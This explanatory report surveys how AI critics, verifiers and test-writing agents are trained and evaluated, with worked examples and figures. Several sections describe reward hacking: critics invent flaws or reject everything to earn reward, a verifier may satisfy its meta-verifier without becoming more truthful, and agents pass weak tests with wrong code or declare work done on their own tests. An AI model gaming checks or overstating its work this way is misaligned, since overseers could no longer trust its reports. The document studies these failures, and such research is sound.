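If the score measured only recall, the first two reviews would both earn 1, and the false claim would go unpenalised. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for recall learned to write far too many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. With a reward based on F1, the model later learned to repeat the same criticism.

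### CriticGPT and planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to comment on short pieces of code, mostly in Python. OpenAI wanted CriticGPT to help the contractors whose ratings were used to train ChatGPT. The contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed more when they had a specific bug to look for. The researchers therefore had them insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, describe each bug, and check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the score for training CriticGPT.

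Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in more than 80% of comparisons on planted bugs. On bugs that ChatGPT had made, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each critique. From a rough extrapolation, McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without training as a critic would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many planted bugs. Testing on planted bugs also favours CriticGPT, because it learned to ignore some kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

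CriticGPT invented problems and nitpicked less often than ChatGPT but much more often than humans. In one example, a function was supposed to open only files inside `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly objected that the code checked only how the path began, so a directory with a similar name would pass. But it also exaggerated the danger of opening the file in read-only mode. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques included fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors working without it.

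Longer critiques were more likely to contain both real bugs and false ones. The researchers used a method called Force Sampling Beam Search to choose a balance after training. It makes the critic begin a comment by quoting part of the code, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats this for four rounds. From the 28 resulting critiques, it selects the one with the highest value of

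reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. If the length modifier adds 0.1 per comment, the short critique ranks higher, by 1.2 to 0.9, but if it adds 0.3, the long one does, by 1.9 to 1.6. McAleese and colleagues did not establish which setting would be best for training ChatGPT.

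### Rewarding the verdict or the revision

It is simple to reward a critic when its verdict matches a known label, but the critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If it rejects a buggy median function because of a sorting error that isn't there, it still earns the full reward. And if 90% of the training programs contain bugs, a critic that rejects everything earns 90% of the maximum reward.

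Another approach is to give the critique to an author agent and reward the critic if the revision succeeds. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for code with a method called CTRL, which runs the revised program in a sandbox. Nobody has to label the critiques, and the reward encourages comments that an author can use.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that rewarding the critic for a correct revised answer made it too conservative and led it to encourage the author to keep wrong answers. They also tried a reward of 1 for a repair, 0.2 for a correct answer that stayed correct, and 0 for a wrong final answer. This made the critic too aggressive and caused more damage to correct answers.

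The critic is aggressive because its reward favours objecting. Let q be the chance that an answer is correct, and suppose an objection repairs half of wrong answers and spoils half of correct ones. The expected reward is 0.2q for approving and 0.5(1 − q) + 0.1q for objecting. Objecting has the higher expected reward whenever q is below about 0.83, so the critic should object even to an answer that is 80% likely to be correct. If the reward were 1 for any correct final answer, objecting would be better only when q is below 0.5. The author agent in this experiment solved about 66% of the problems without help, so under that second reward a critic that could not tell right answers from wrong ones would usually do best by approving everything.

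Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. They first rewarded it for correct verdicts. In the second stage they rewarded it mainly for successful revisions, with a smaller reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model. The table shows results on competition mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-3B as both author and critic.

| Training of the critic | Correct verdicts | Final accuracy |
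|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 36.9% |
| Imitating example critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Reward for the revision (CTRL) | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Reward for the verdict (first stage only) | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The critic rewarded only for its verdicts judged answers much better than the CTRL critic did, but its advice did not lead to more correct answers. Xi and colleagues report that with the fully trained critic, taking a majority vote over reviewed and revised answers used computation more efficiently than voting over three times as many unreviewed answers.

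A critic rewarded for successful revisions can still receive the reward while contributing little. The author may repair its work after any request to try again, or the critic may solve the task itself and put the answer in its review. The critic also is not penalised for invented objections if the author ignores them, as the author agent in Tanveer's experiment did with 15 of 18 false rejections. *ReCrit* (2026) found that a reward for the final solution alone produced a net gain of only 0.17 points, because repairs and damage almost cancelled out. Most of *ReCrit*'s improvement came from scoring repaired, preserved, damaged and unchanged solutions separately.

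Some work, such as an essay, has no single correct revision to check against. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) instead rewards critiques that lead to revisions a judge prefers, but acknowledges that this estimates a critique's usefulness inaccurately. This method could also reward advice that makes the text longer or more polished without correcting it.

### Checking that the flaw exists

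A second model can check the objections directly. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train a verifier for mathematical proofs. Experts scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The verifier listed the problems it found and predicted the score. If it used the required format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score.

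This reward had the weakness of any reward for verdicts. The verifier could give a flawed proof the correct score of 0, justify it with an invented error and earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses, and used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*. This second model checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. The full reward became

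format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's quality score

If the critic invents a problem but still gives the right score, the score reward is 1, and multiplying it by a quality score of 0 gives 0.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained equally accurate. However, the meta-verifier that measured this improvement had also supplied the reward, so the verifier may have learned to satisfy it without becoming that much more truthful. Shao and colleagues also trained a proof-writing model with the verifier's scores as its reward, and human experts judged that this model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is stronger evidence that the verifier was useful overall, though it doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

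The meta-verifier also helped label new proofs. The system generated several independent analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier checked the problems they reported several times. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no reported problem was confirmed, the proof received a 1, which marked it as correct. The system discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. A flawed proof would enter the training data as correct if every analysis missed the flaw, which could reinforce the verifier's blind spots.

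Checking that objections are valid does not make a critic thorough. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to criticise machine-learning papers and removed parts of its reward to see what each contributed. The full reward uses one model to check whether a criticism's premises are correct and another to check whether the criticism threatens a main claim. A third component, the matcher, compares the criticisms with a list of known good ones to estimate recall.

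| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1% |
| No matcher | 65.0% | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| No check of the premises | 13.1% | 53.0% | 17.6% |
| No check of importance | 52.8% | 35.2% | 36.1% |

Without the matcher, the critic could earn its reward with a few safe objections. Most of its criticisms failed the quality test when nothing checked their premises. When Ryu and colleagues used a weaker model to check the premises, precision fell by 27 points.

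### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of its Codex models. They deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision, because developers stop using a tool that bothers them with false alarms. They wanted the reviewer to make comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

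For example, suppose reporting a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is worth making only if it is at least 37.5% likely to be correct. If reporting a typo saves only two minutes, the comment is not worth 10 minutes of checking even if it is certainly correct.

OpenAI uses different settings for automated checks when it trains models to write code than when it reviews real projects. In training, the checks favour recall because a false alarm interrupts nobody. They can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer for real projects often has to guess what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a code-writing model trained to satisfy the deployed reviewer might learn overcautious habits that make its code harder to review.

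The reviewer can search the whole repository and run code, whereas CriticGPT saw only a short piece of code. Giving an ordinary GPT-5 model this access helped it find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms, and training improved the results further.

By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. A change doesn't prove that the comment was right, since authors sometimes act on bad advice. These figures don't measure recall either, because a missed bug produces no comment. OpenAI says fewer merged pull requests needed bug fixes later, but gives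 no number.

The reviewer and the code-writing agent use the same model, so they may share blind spots. In a test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than of those in code written by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

### Trained critics and stronger general models

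A trained critic can match a stronger general model on the kind of work it trained on. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-check, a bug-finding model that the companies Cognition and Applied Compute made by training an open-source model. The training data paired code changes that had introduced bugs in public repositories with the later fixes. Before training, the model's F1 was 0.09 below that of Claude Opus 4.6 on held-out examples from this dataset, and training closed the gap. On bugs from Cognition's own code, which the training data did not include, the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.29, but Opus was still much better. SWE-check was also cheaper and about ten times faster. These are the companies' own results for a product they sell.

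The developers also had to adjust the balance between precision and recall. They used a general form of F1,

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

in which a β below 1 gives precision more weight. Early versions used β = 1 and reported bugs in many harmless changes, so the developers switched to 0.5. But training was not the only remedy for false alarms. Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026) says that some came from a missing tool, because the model could not easily look up how the code defined a variable. The developers added the tool and trained the model again.

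PaperCritic, a 4-billion-parameter model, did better than the strongest general models in one test. Its F1 was 45.1%, compared with 39.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 39.1% for Claude Opus 5, both prompted to review the same papers. Claude found more of the known problems (73.8%, compared with 51.4% for PaperCritic), but its precision was only 29.3%. PaperCritic had an advantage because the test papers and their quality labels came from the same process as its training data. An 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of only 34.9%, so the method does not reliably beat general models even on this test. Training on papers also helped little with code review, where it raised PaperCritic's F1 from 7.2% to 10.5%.

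A general model can improve without further training if it gets better tools and instructions. In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored an F1 of 25.1% in a harness designed for code review and 11.6% in Claude Code, a general coding harness. A comparison that gives the general model a poor harness can therefore overstate a trained critic's advantage.

No 2026 comparison seems to test a trained critic against a stronger general model with good tools at similar cost. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a set of 270 reviews with tools cost $23.30 with Claude Opus 5.5, $8.77 with Sonnet 5.5 and $1.23 with Haiku 5.5, or about 9, 3 and 0.5 cents per review. A critic that costs a tenth as much as Opus would still cost more than Haiku. A fair test would give each system the same budget, so that a cheap critic could review the same patch several times.

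Whether training a critic saves money also depends on the number of reviews. If a company spends $50,000 to train a critic that saves 8 cents per review, it breaks even after 625,000 reviews. At the volume OpenAI reported, that would take about six days. A company with 500 pull requests a day would need more than three years, and by then a newer general model would probably be better and cheaper.

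## Agents that write tests, and the source of the right answer

A critic that can run code sees what a program does, but it also needs a test oracle, a source for what the program should do. Software engineers call the difficulty of finding one the *oracle problem*. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) described programs whose output nobody can practically check, such as those that compute an answer nobody knows yet. Barr and colleagues surveyed the problem in 2015. When a language model writes tests, it usually makes up the expected outputs itself, and it can get them wrong for the same reason that the code's author gets the code wrong.

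### A wrong program that passes its tests

Suppose a shop asks for a function that takes 10% off orders above 100 euros, so an order of exactly 100 gets no discount. The author agent misreads "above 100" as "100 or more", writes the function that way, and then writes three tests.

| Order total | Price the shop wants | Price the code returns | Price the test expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
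| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | Pass |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 | Pass |
| 150 | 135 | 135 | 135 | Pass |

The test for 100 is worse than no test, because if another agent later corrected the function, the test would fail and the harness would send the correct code back for repair. Deleting the test would prevent this, but the remaining two tests would still miss the bug.

### Where an expected answer can come from

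The table lists possible oracles for the discount function. Each can settle some questions and leaves others open.

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | The price at exactly 100, if the tester reads the wording correctly | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Earlier version of the program | Which prices have changed | Whether the old prices were right |
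| Property of all outputs | No price is negative or higher than the total | Both readings of "above 100" have this property |
| Relation between outputs | Entering the same items in a different order gives the same price | The price may be wrong both times |
| Second implementation | The totals on which two programs disagree | Which program is right, and any error they share |
| Proof checker | The code meets a formal statement for every total | Whether the statement says what the shop meant |
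| A person | What the shop meant | Cases that nobody asks the person about |

A tester can also be wrong about a property. It might assume that a larger order never costs less than a smaller one, but under the shop's rule an order of 101 euros costs 90.90 and an order of 100 costs 100. A test based on that assumption would reject the correct function. Asking a person is more reliable here and need not take long, because someone at the shop can say what a 100-euro order costs without reading any code.

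Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much a written specification helps. Claude models wrote small functions from short requests that left out some requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests, and failed tests triggered a repair. In one condition, the tester saw only the request and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases. When it also saw the full specification as a list of rules, the share of correct final programs was 38 percentage points higher.

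The difference in results came from the content of the specification. A tester that received it as a plain paragraph caught 27 of 30 bugs, while one that planned its test cases without it caught 2. Tests written without the specification also failed 33% of the correct programs, while tests written from the rules failed none. A property-based tester, which checks general properties on many generated inputs, caught 28 of the 30 bugs but invented requirements.

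The tester with the specification had information that the code's author lacked, so the experiment mostly measures how much the missing requirements helped. A developer who has a full specification could give it to the code's author from the start. The specification made no difference on algorithmic problems whose requests were already complete.

### Tests before or after the code

A developer who wants an agent to write tests has to decide whether it writes them before or after the code is written, whether the same agent writes both, and whether the test writer sees the code. An agent that sees the code can test particular branches, but it may mistake what the code does for what it should do. An agent that works from the request alone avoids this mistake but can still misread the request in the same way as the agent that writes the code.

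CodeT, published in 2023, has one model write many programs and many tests for a task. It groups the programs that pass the same tests and scores each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass. Suppose a model writes ten discount functions and ten tests for an order of exactly 100 euros. If six functions and seven tests contain the misreading, that group scores 42, and the correct group, with four functions and three tests, scores 12. Scoring by agreement therefore filters out occasional errors but reinforces an error that the model usually makes.

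AgentCoder, another early system, had a separate agent write the tests from the request without seeing the code. By the time of the survey *From LLMs to LLM-based Agents for Software Engineering* (2024), most agent systems for generating tests used several agents. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* describes a more recent system that compares how candidate programs behave and designs inputs likely to expose errors. If two programs disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one.

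Newer experiments support hiding the code from the tester. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected wrong programs that models had written for three sets of Python tasks. They left out programs that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, because those bugs were too easy to find. Five models then wrote tests, and a bug counted as detected if a test failed on the wrong program and passed on a reference program.

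Tests detected about 14% of the bugs when the conversation already contained the wrong program, as if the model had just written it, and 25% when they were written from the task description in a new session. Once a model had seen the code, the description seemed to have little effect on its tests. Tests based on both detected only 1.9 percentage points more of the bugs than tests based on the code alone, and 13.2 points fewer than tests based on the description alone.

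Prompting the models to reason step by step or check their tests did not remove this disadvantage. When Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code and had to verify its tests, it wrote 7,789 tests but detected fewer bugs than it did with the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone. Even the tests written without seeing the code missed three quarters of the bugs.

### Author agents that test their own work

Author agents often write their own tests, but this seems to make little difference to how many tasks they solve. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 created test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking did so for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

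That comparison doesn't separate the effect of testing habits from the effect of ability, so the researchers also changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of solved issues changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, and none of the differences was significant. The agents started or stopped writing test files as requested on 37% to 93% of the tasks, depending on the model, and this incomplete compliance would weaken any effect.

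One reason for the small effect may be that the files contained more statements that print a value than assertions, which state a condition that must hold. A printed price of 90 euros for a 100-euro order helps only if the agent knows that the price should be 100.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that coding agents declare a request done once their own tests pass, although those tests barely lower the chance of a mistake. Having another agent write tests after the code was finished did not solve this. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, separately reviewed a correct and an incorrect implementation of each request. The models could write and run tests, but they told right from wrong in only 4% to 19% of the pairs. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the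 correct ones.

### A separate tester with frozen tests

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a test agent and a repair agent, which both receive a software issue and the faulty code but work in separate sessions. The test agent never sees the repair. It writes a test, the command that runs it and a description of the behaviour it checks. The harness runs the test on the faulty code and accepts it only if it fails, since a test that passes on the faulty code cannot expose the bug. The test agent has five attempts to produce an accepted test.

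The harness then freezes the test, and the repair agent can revise its patch up to five times in response to the results. A patch that passes goes straight to the benchmark's hidden tests, which determine whether the issue is solved. The repair agent can also submit a patch that fails if it judges the test to be wrong.

The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen-3.5-35B as the repair agent. A test counts as valid if it fails on the faulty code and passes on the reference repair.

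| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Issues solved, original repair agent | Issues solved, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen, untrained | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's hidden tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained model did more harm than good. The harness accepts a test that fails on every program, including a correct one, and a repair agent that tries to satisfy such a test may break a working patch. Any false rejection can cause this damage, but a failed test may look more convincing than a written objection.

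A valid test can still be too weak. Suppose the faulty discount function gives no discount at all. A test that expects 135 for an order of 150 fails on the faulty code and passes on the correct version, but it also passes a patch that starts the discount at exactly 100. Tao and colleagues therefore ran each valid test on up to eight other patches, already labelled right or wrong, and calculated

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct patches that pass + share of wrong patches that fail)

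A valid test earned a training reward of 0.2 if its balanced accuracy was below 0.8, 0.5 if it was higher but not perfect, and 1 if it was perfect. For example, a test that passes all four correct patches and fails two of four wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.75, so it earns 0.2. Very long runs earned half as much. After training only on Python, the test agent produced valid tests for 67% of Rust issues but only 2.4% of Java issues.

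One test often covers too little of a larger task. On SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks tend to require more changes in behaviour, tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the same model's success rate by only 0.7 points, compared with 11.8 points for the hidden tests.

The trained pair scored 72.6%, 11.4 points higher than the original agent without tests, but it also used more computation. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from separating test writing from repair, because no condition had the repair agent write and freeze its own test. Tao and colleagues point out that the two agents can still misread the issue in the same way.

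Models other than Qwen also write low-quality tests. In *REAgent* (2026), a plain prompt produced correct tests in 13% of cases on average. A more elaborate method averaged between 23% and 46%, and the share of correct tests rose with more iterations. *REAgent* still reports that imperfect tests improved results overall, so a team has to measure the tests' effect on finished work as well as their quality.

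### Coverage and mutation testing

Developers often judge tests by *coverage*, the share of the program's lines or branches that run during testing. The three tests of the discount function run all its lines, so their line coverage is 100%. It would still be 100% if someone deleted the expected prices, because coverage only records which code ran.

*Mutation testing* is stricter. A program makes small changes to the code, such as replacing "at least 100" with "more than 100", and runs the tests on each altered version, or mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Tests without expected values get low scores because they fail only on mutants that crash.

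But mutation testing assumes the original program is right. In the discount example, the mutant with "more than 100" is the function the shop asked for. The mistaken test for 100 rejects this correct mutant, which raises the mutation score.

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) examined coverage and mutation scores for 101,123 tests that 11 models wrote for real Java code. Both were useful for comparing models when the code was correct and the tests were meant to catch later bugs. When the code might already be wrong, coverage was unreliable, and mutation testing could not be used because it requires tests that pass on the original program, which excludes the tests that expose its bug.

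Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment shows the same problem with coverage. Average line coverage was above 95% for every model, whether it wrote the tests in a new session or after the wrong program in the same conversation. The tests written from the description alone often exercised fewer bugs yet detected more of them, probably because more of their expected values were right. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly found that deriving expected outputs from a natural-language specification caught more faults, but people still had to check those outputs.

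### Tests written by people

Tests written by human developers can be wrong too. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The rate among the other problems is probably lower, since flawed tests are one reason models keep failing a problem. In a later audit, which Cuadron and Gupta cite, OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks broken, some because their descriptions were incomplete or misleading.

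These flaws affect experiments that use the benchmarks as an oracle. If a hidden test requires an error message that the issue never mentions, a correct patch with a different message fails. An agent that sees the failed test can copy the message and pass. Some of the improvement that Tao and colleagues measured with hidden tests may therefore come from the repair agent learning requirements that the issue left out.

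Tests written by humans can also pass wrong code. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human changes to open-source projects with changes by language models and ran the projects' own tests. GPT-4o's versions passed 124 test suites, more than those of the other two models. The researchers also compared all 212 changes with the human versions and traced the code by hand, and found that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

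### Formal proof

A proof can cover every possible input, which tests cannot do for most programs. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes a claim and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks each step against fixed rules. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes proof assistants as sound, deterministic verifiers and ranks them above executable tests, with human judgment and model opinion near the bottom.

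This ranking covers only how far one can trust the verdict, and the formal claim itself may still be the wrong one. Whoever wrote the discount function could state that the price is 90% of the total when the total is at least 100, and the full total otherwise. The function satisfies this claim and Lean would accept a proof of it, but the shop would lose 10 euros on every order of exactly 100.

A mistranslated theorem can even apply to nothing. If its formal version covers only numbers greater than 5 and less than 3, a valid proof can establish any conclusion about them, because no such numbers exist.

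In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians who review those have to check the whole argument. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, Lean checks the steps, but somebody still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the claim in the text. A second model could do this, but it may misread the claim in the same way as the model that formalised it.

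## Choosing among many attempts with an imperfect judge

A proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, so an author agent can write a thousand proofs and submit the first one that passes. Developers do the same with test suites and model judges, which accept some wrong work. This method, *repeated sampling*, makes the author more likely to produce at least one right answer, but it also gives an imperfect verifier more chances to accept a wrong one.

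### Coverage and selected accuracy

*Coverage* is the share of problems on which at least one attempt is correct. *Selected accuracy* is the share on which the system submits a correct attempt. It can't exceed coverage, and the gap between the two is the share of problems on which the system had a correct attempt but failed to submit one.

In an early version of the method, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*) had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They used these labels to train a verifier to estimate the probability that a solution was right. For each new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and submitted the one with the highest score. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter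 model that answered once. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a longer search is more likely to find solutions that fool the verifier.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) allowed up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems it solved in at least one attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When a majority vote or a reward model chose the answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

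Coverage can also include lucky guesses. The tiny model Pythia-160M was right on 0.27% of single attempts at MATH problems but reached 57% coverage with 10,000 attempts per problem, probably by guessing some of the answers. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning in 105 solutions with correct answers and found over 90% of it valid, but those solutions came from a stronger model working on easier problems.

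On SWE-bench Lite, another set of SWE-bench issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. With five attempts, it solved more issues than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one, at less than a third of the cost. However, the successful attempts were identified using the benchmark's own tests, which a developer with a new bug doesn't have.

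### The limit

Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right attempts with probability s and wrong ones with probability f. (In the formula for a review round, f was the rate of false rejection. Here it is the rate of false acceptance.) An attempt is right and accepted with probability ps, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. In all other cases the verifier rejects it and the author tries again with the same probabilities. Rejections therefore don't change the ratio of right to wrong among accepted attempts, and the first accepted attempt is right with probability

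ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

This limit doesn't depend on the number of attempts. If the author may make at most N attempts, the verifier accepts one with probability 1 − (1 − ps − (1 − p)f)^N, and the chance of submitting a right answer is that probability multiplied by the limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same result for a system that picks at random among all accepted attempts.

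The table uses s = 0.9 and f = 0.05. In the remaining cases, the verifier accepts nothing.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Attempts allowed | Coverage | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 51% | 26% |
| 10% | 100 | over 99% | 67% | 33% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 7% | 38% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 15% | 84% |

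Under this formula, extra attempts never lower the chance of a right answer. They also produce answers to problems that would otherwise have none, but on hard problems most of those answers are wrong. At p = 0.01, going from 1 attempt to 100 adds about 14 percentage points of right answers and 79 of wrong ones. The harm from the wrong answers can outweigh the benefit of the right ones, because a developer knows that a problem without an answer is unsolved but may not notice a wrong answer that passed the check.

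Equivalently, the verifier multiplies the odds that an attempt is right by s/f, which is 18 here. Odds of 1 to 1 become 18 to 1, or 95%, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 18 to 99, or 15%. False rejections matter much less than false acceptances. At p = 0.01, a verifier that accepted every right answer would raise the limit from 15% to 17%, while one that accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers would raise it to 90%.

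### When the judge repeats its mistakes

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each verdict depends only on whether the attempt is right. Real verdicts also depend on what the answer says. A judge that doesn't know some fact and therefore accepts a wrong answer will probably accept the same answer again, and other judges may too. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. A third of these answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

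This reduces the value of checking twice. At p = 0.01, a second independent check would multiply the odds by 18 again and raise the accuracy of accepted answers from 15% to 77%, but a second check adds nothing if the same wrong answers pass both times.

False acceptances can also cluster on particular problems. Suppose f averages 5% because the judge accepts every wrong answer to one problem in twenty and no wrong answers to the others. At p = 0.1, unlimited attempts then solve the other nineteen problems, and overall accuracy is about 95%, compared with 67% if f is 5% everywhere. A limit calculated from average rates can therefore be too low, although more attempts won't solve the twentieth. Iyengar found this pattern in programming contests, where the public tests accepted no wrong programs for most problems but many for a few.

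Author agents also repeat their mistakes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solves only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding attempts by a second model, Gemma-7B, raised success by 1.6 points, but the gain would have been about 5 points if the two models had failed independently.

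### Weak models with imperfect tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined whether a weak model can match a strong one by trying until its code passes the tests. The study used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of small Python tasks, with the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check whether the accepted programs were right. One model's function for returning the positive numbers in a list also rounded them down to integers, but it was accepted because the original tests contained only integers.

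The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. For some models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they would not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

The researchers then gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for a wrong program that passed, and gave 0 for returning no program. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even though the score did not count the computation used. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero.

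There is a best number of attempts because programs accepted on later attempts are less likely to be right. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on values observed for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.87 on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 0.13 on hard ones. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of wrong ones. The probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83% after one rejection and to 97% after two. A program that passes is therefore right 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If accepting a wrong program does c times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, an attempt is worth making only when an accepted program would be right with a probability above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when c is 1 and 80% when c is 4, so the author should stop after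 two attempts in the first case and after one in the second.

These numbers come from small tasks and older models. The best number of attempts varied a lot between models, for reasons the researchers could not identify. For Code Llama, the share of false acceptances rose only gradually with more attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the difference between weak and strong models.

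### Later evidence on the limit

Work from 2026 supports the limit but shows that f depends on the model that wrote the program as well as on the verifier. Iyengar reanalysed programs that 17 models wrote for HumanEval. The benchmark's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar's measure is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and it rises as models improve.

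Both can be true because strong models make fewer mistakes, but subtler ones. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. If the tests accept every right program and accept wrong ones at Iyengar's rates, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are right, compared with 97% of the strong model's. A developer who switches to a better author model should measure f again, since the old figure may be too low. Verifiers that give scores are easier to adjust. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from the stronger of two authors. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each author, 9 of 19 did.

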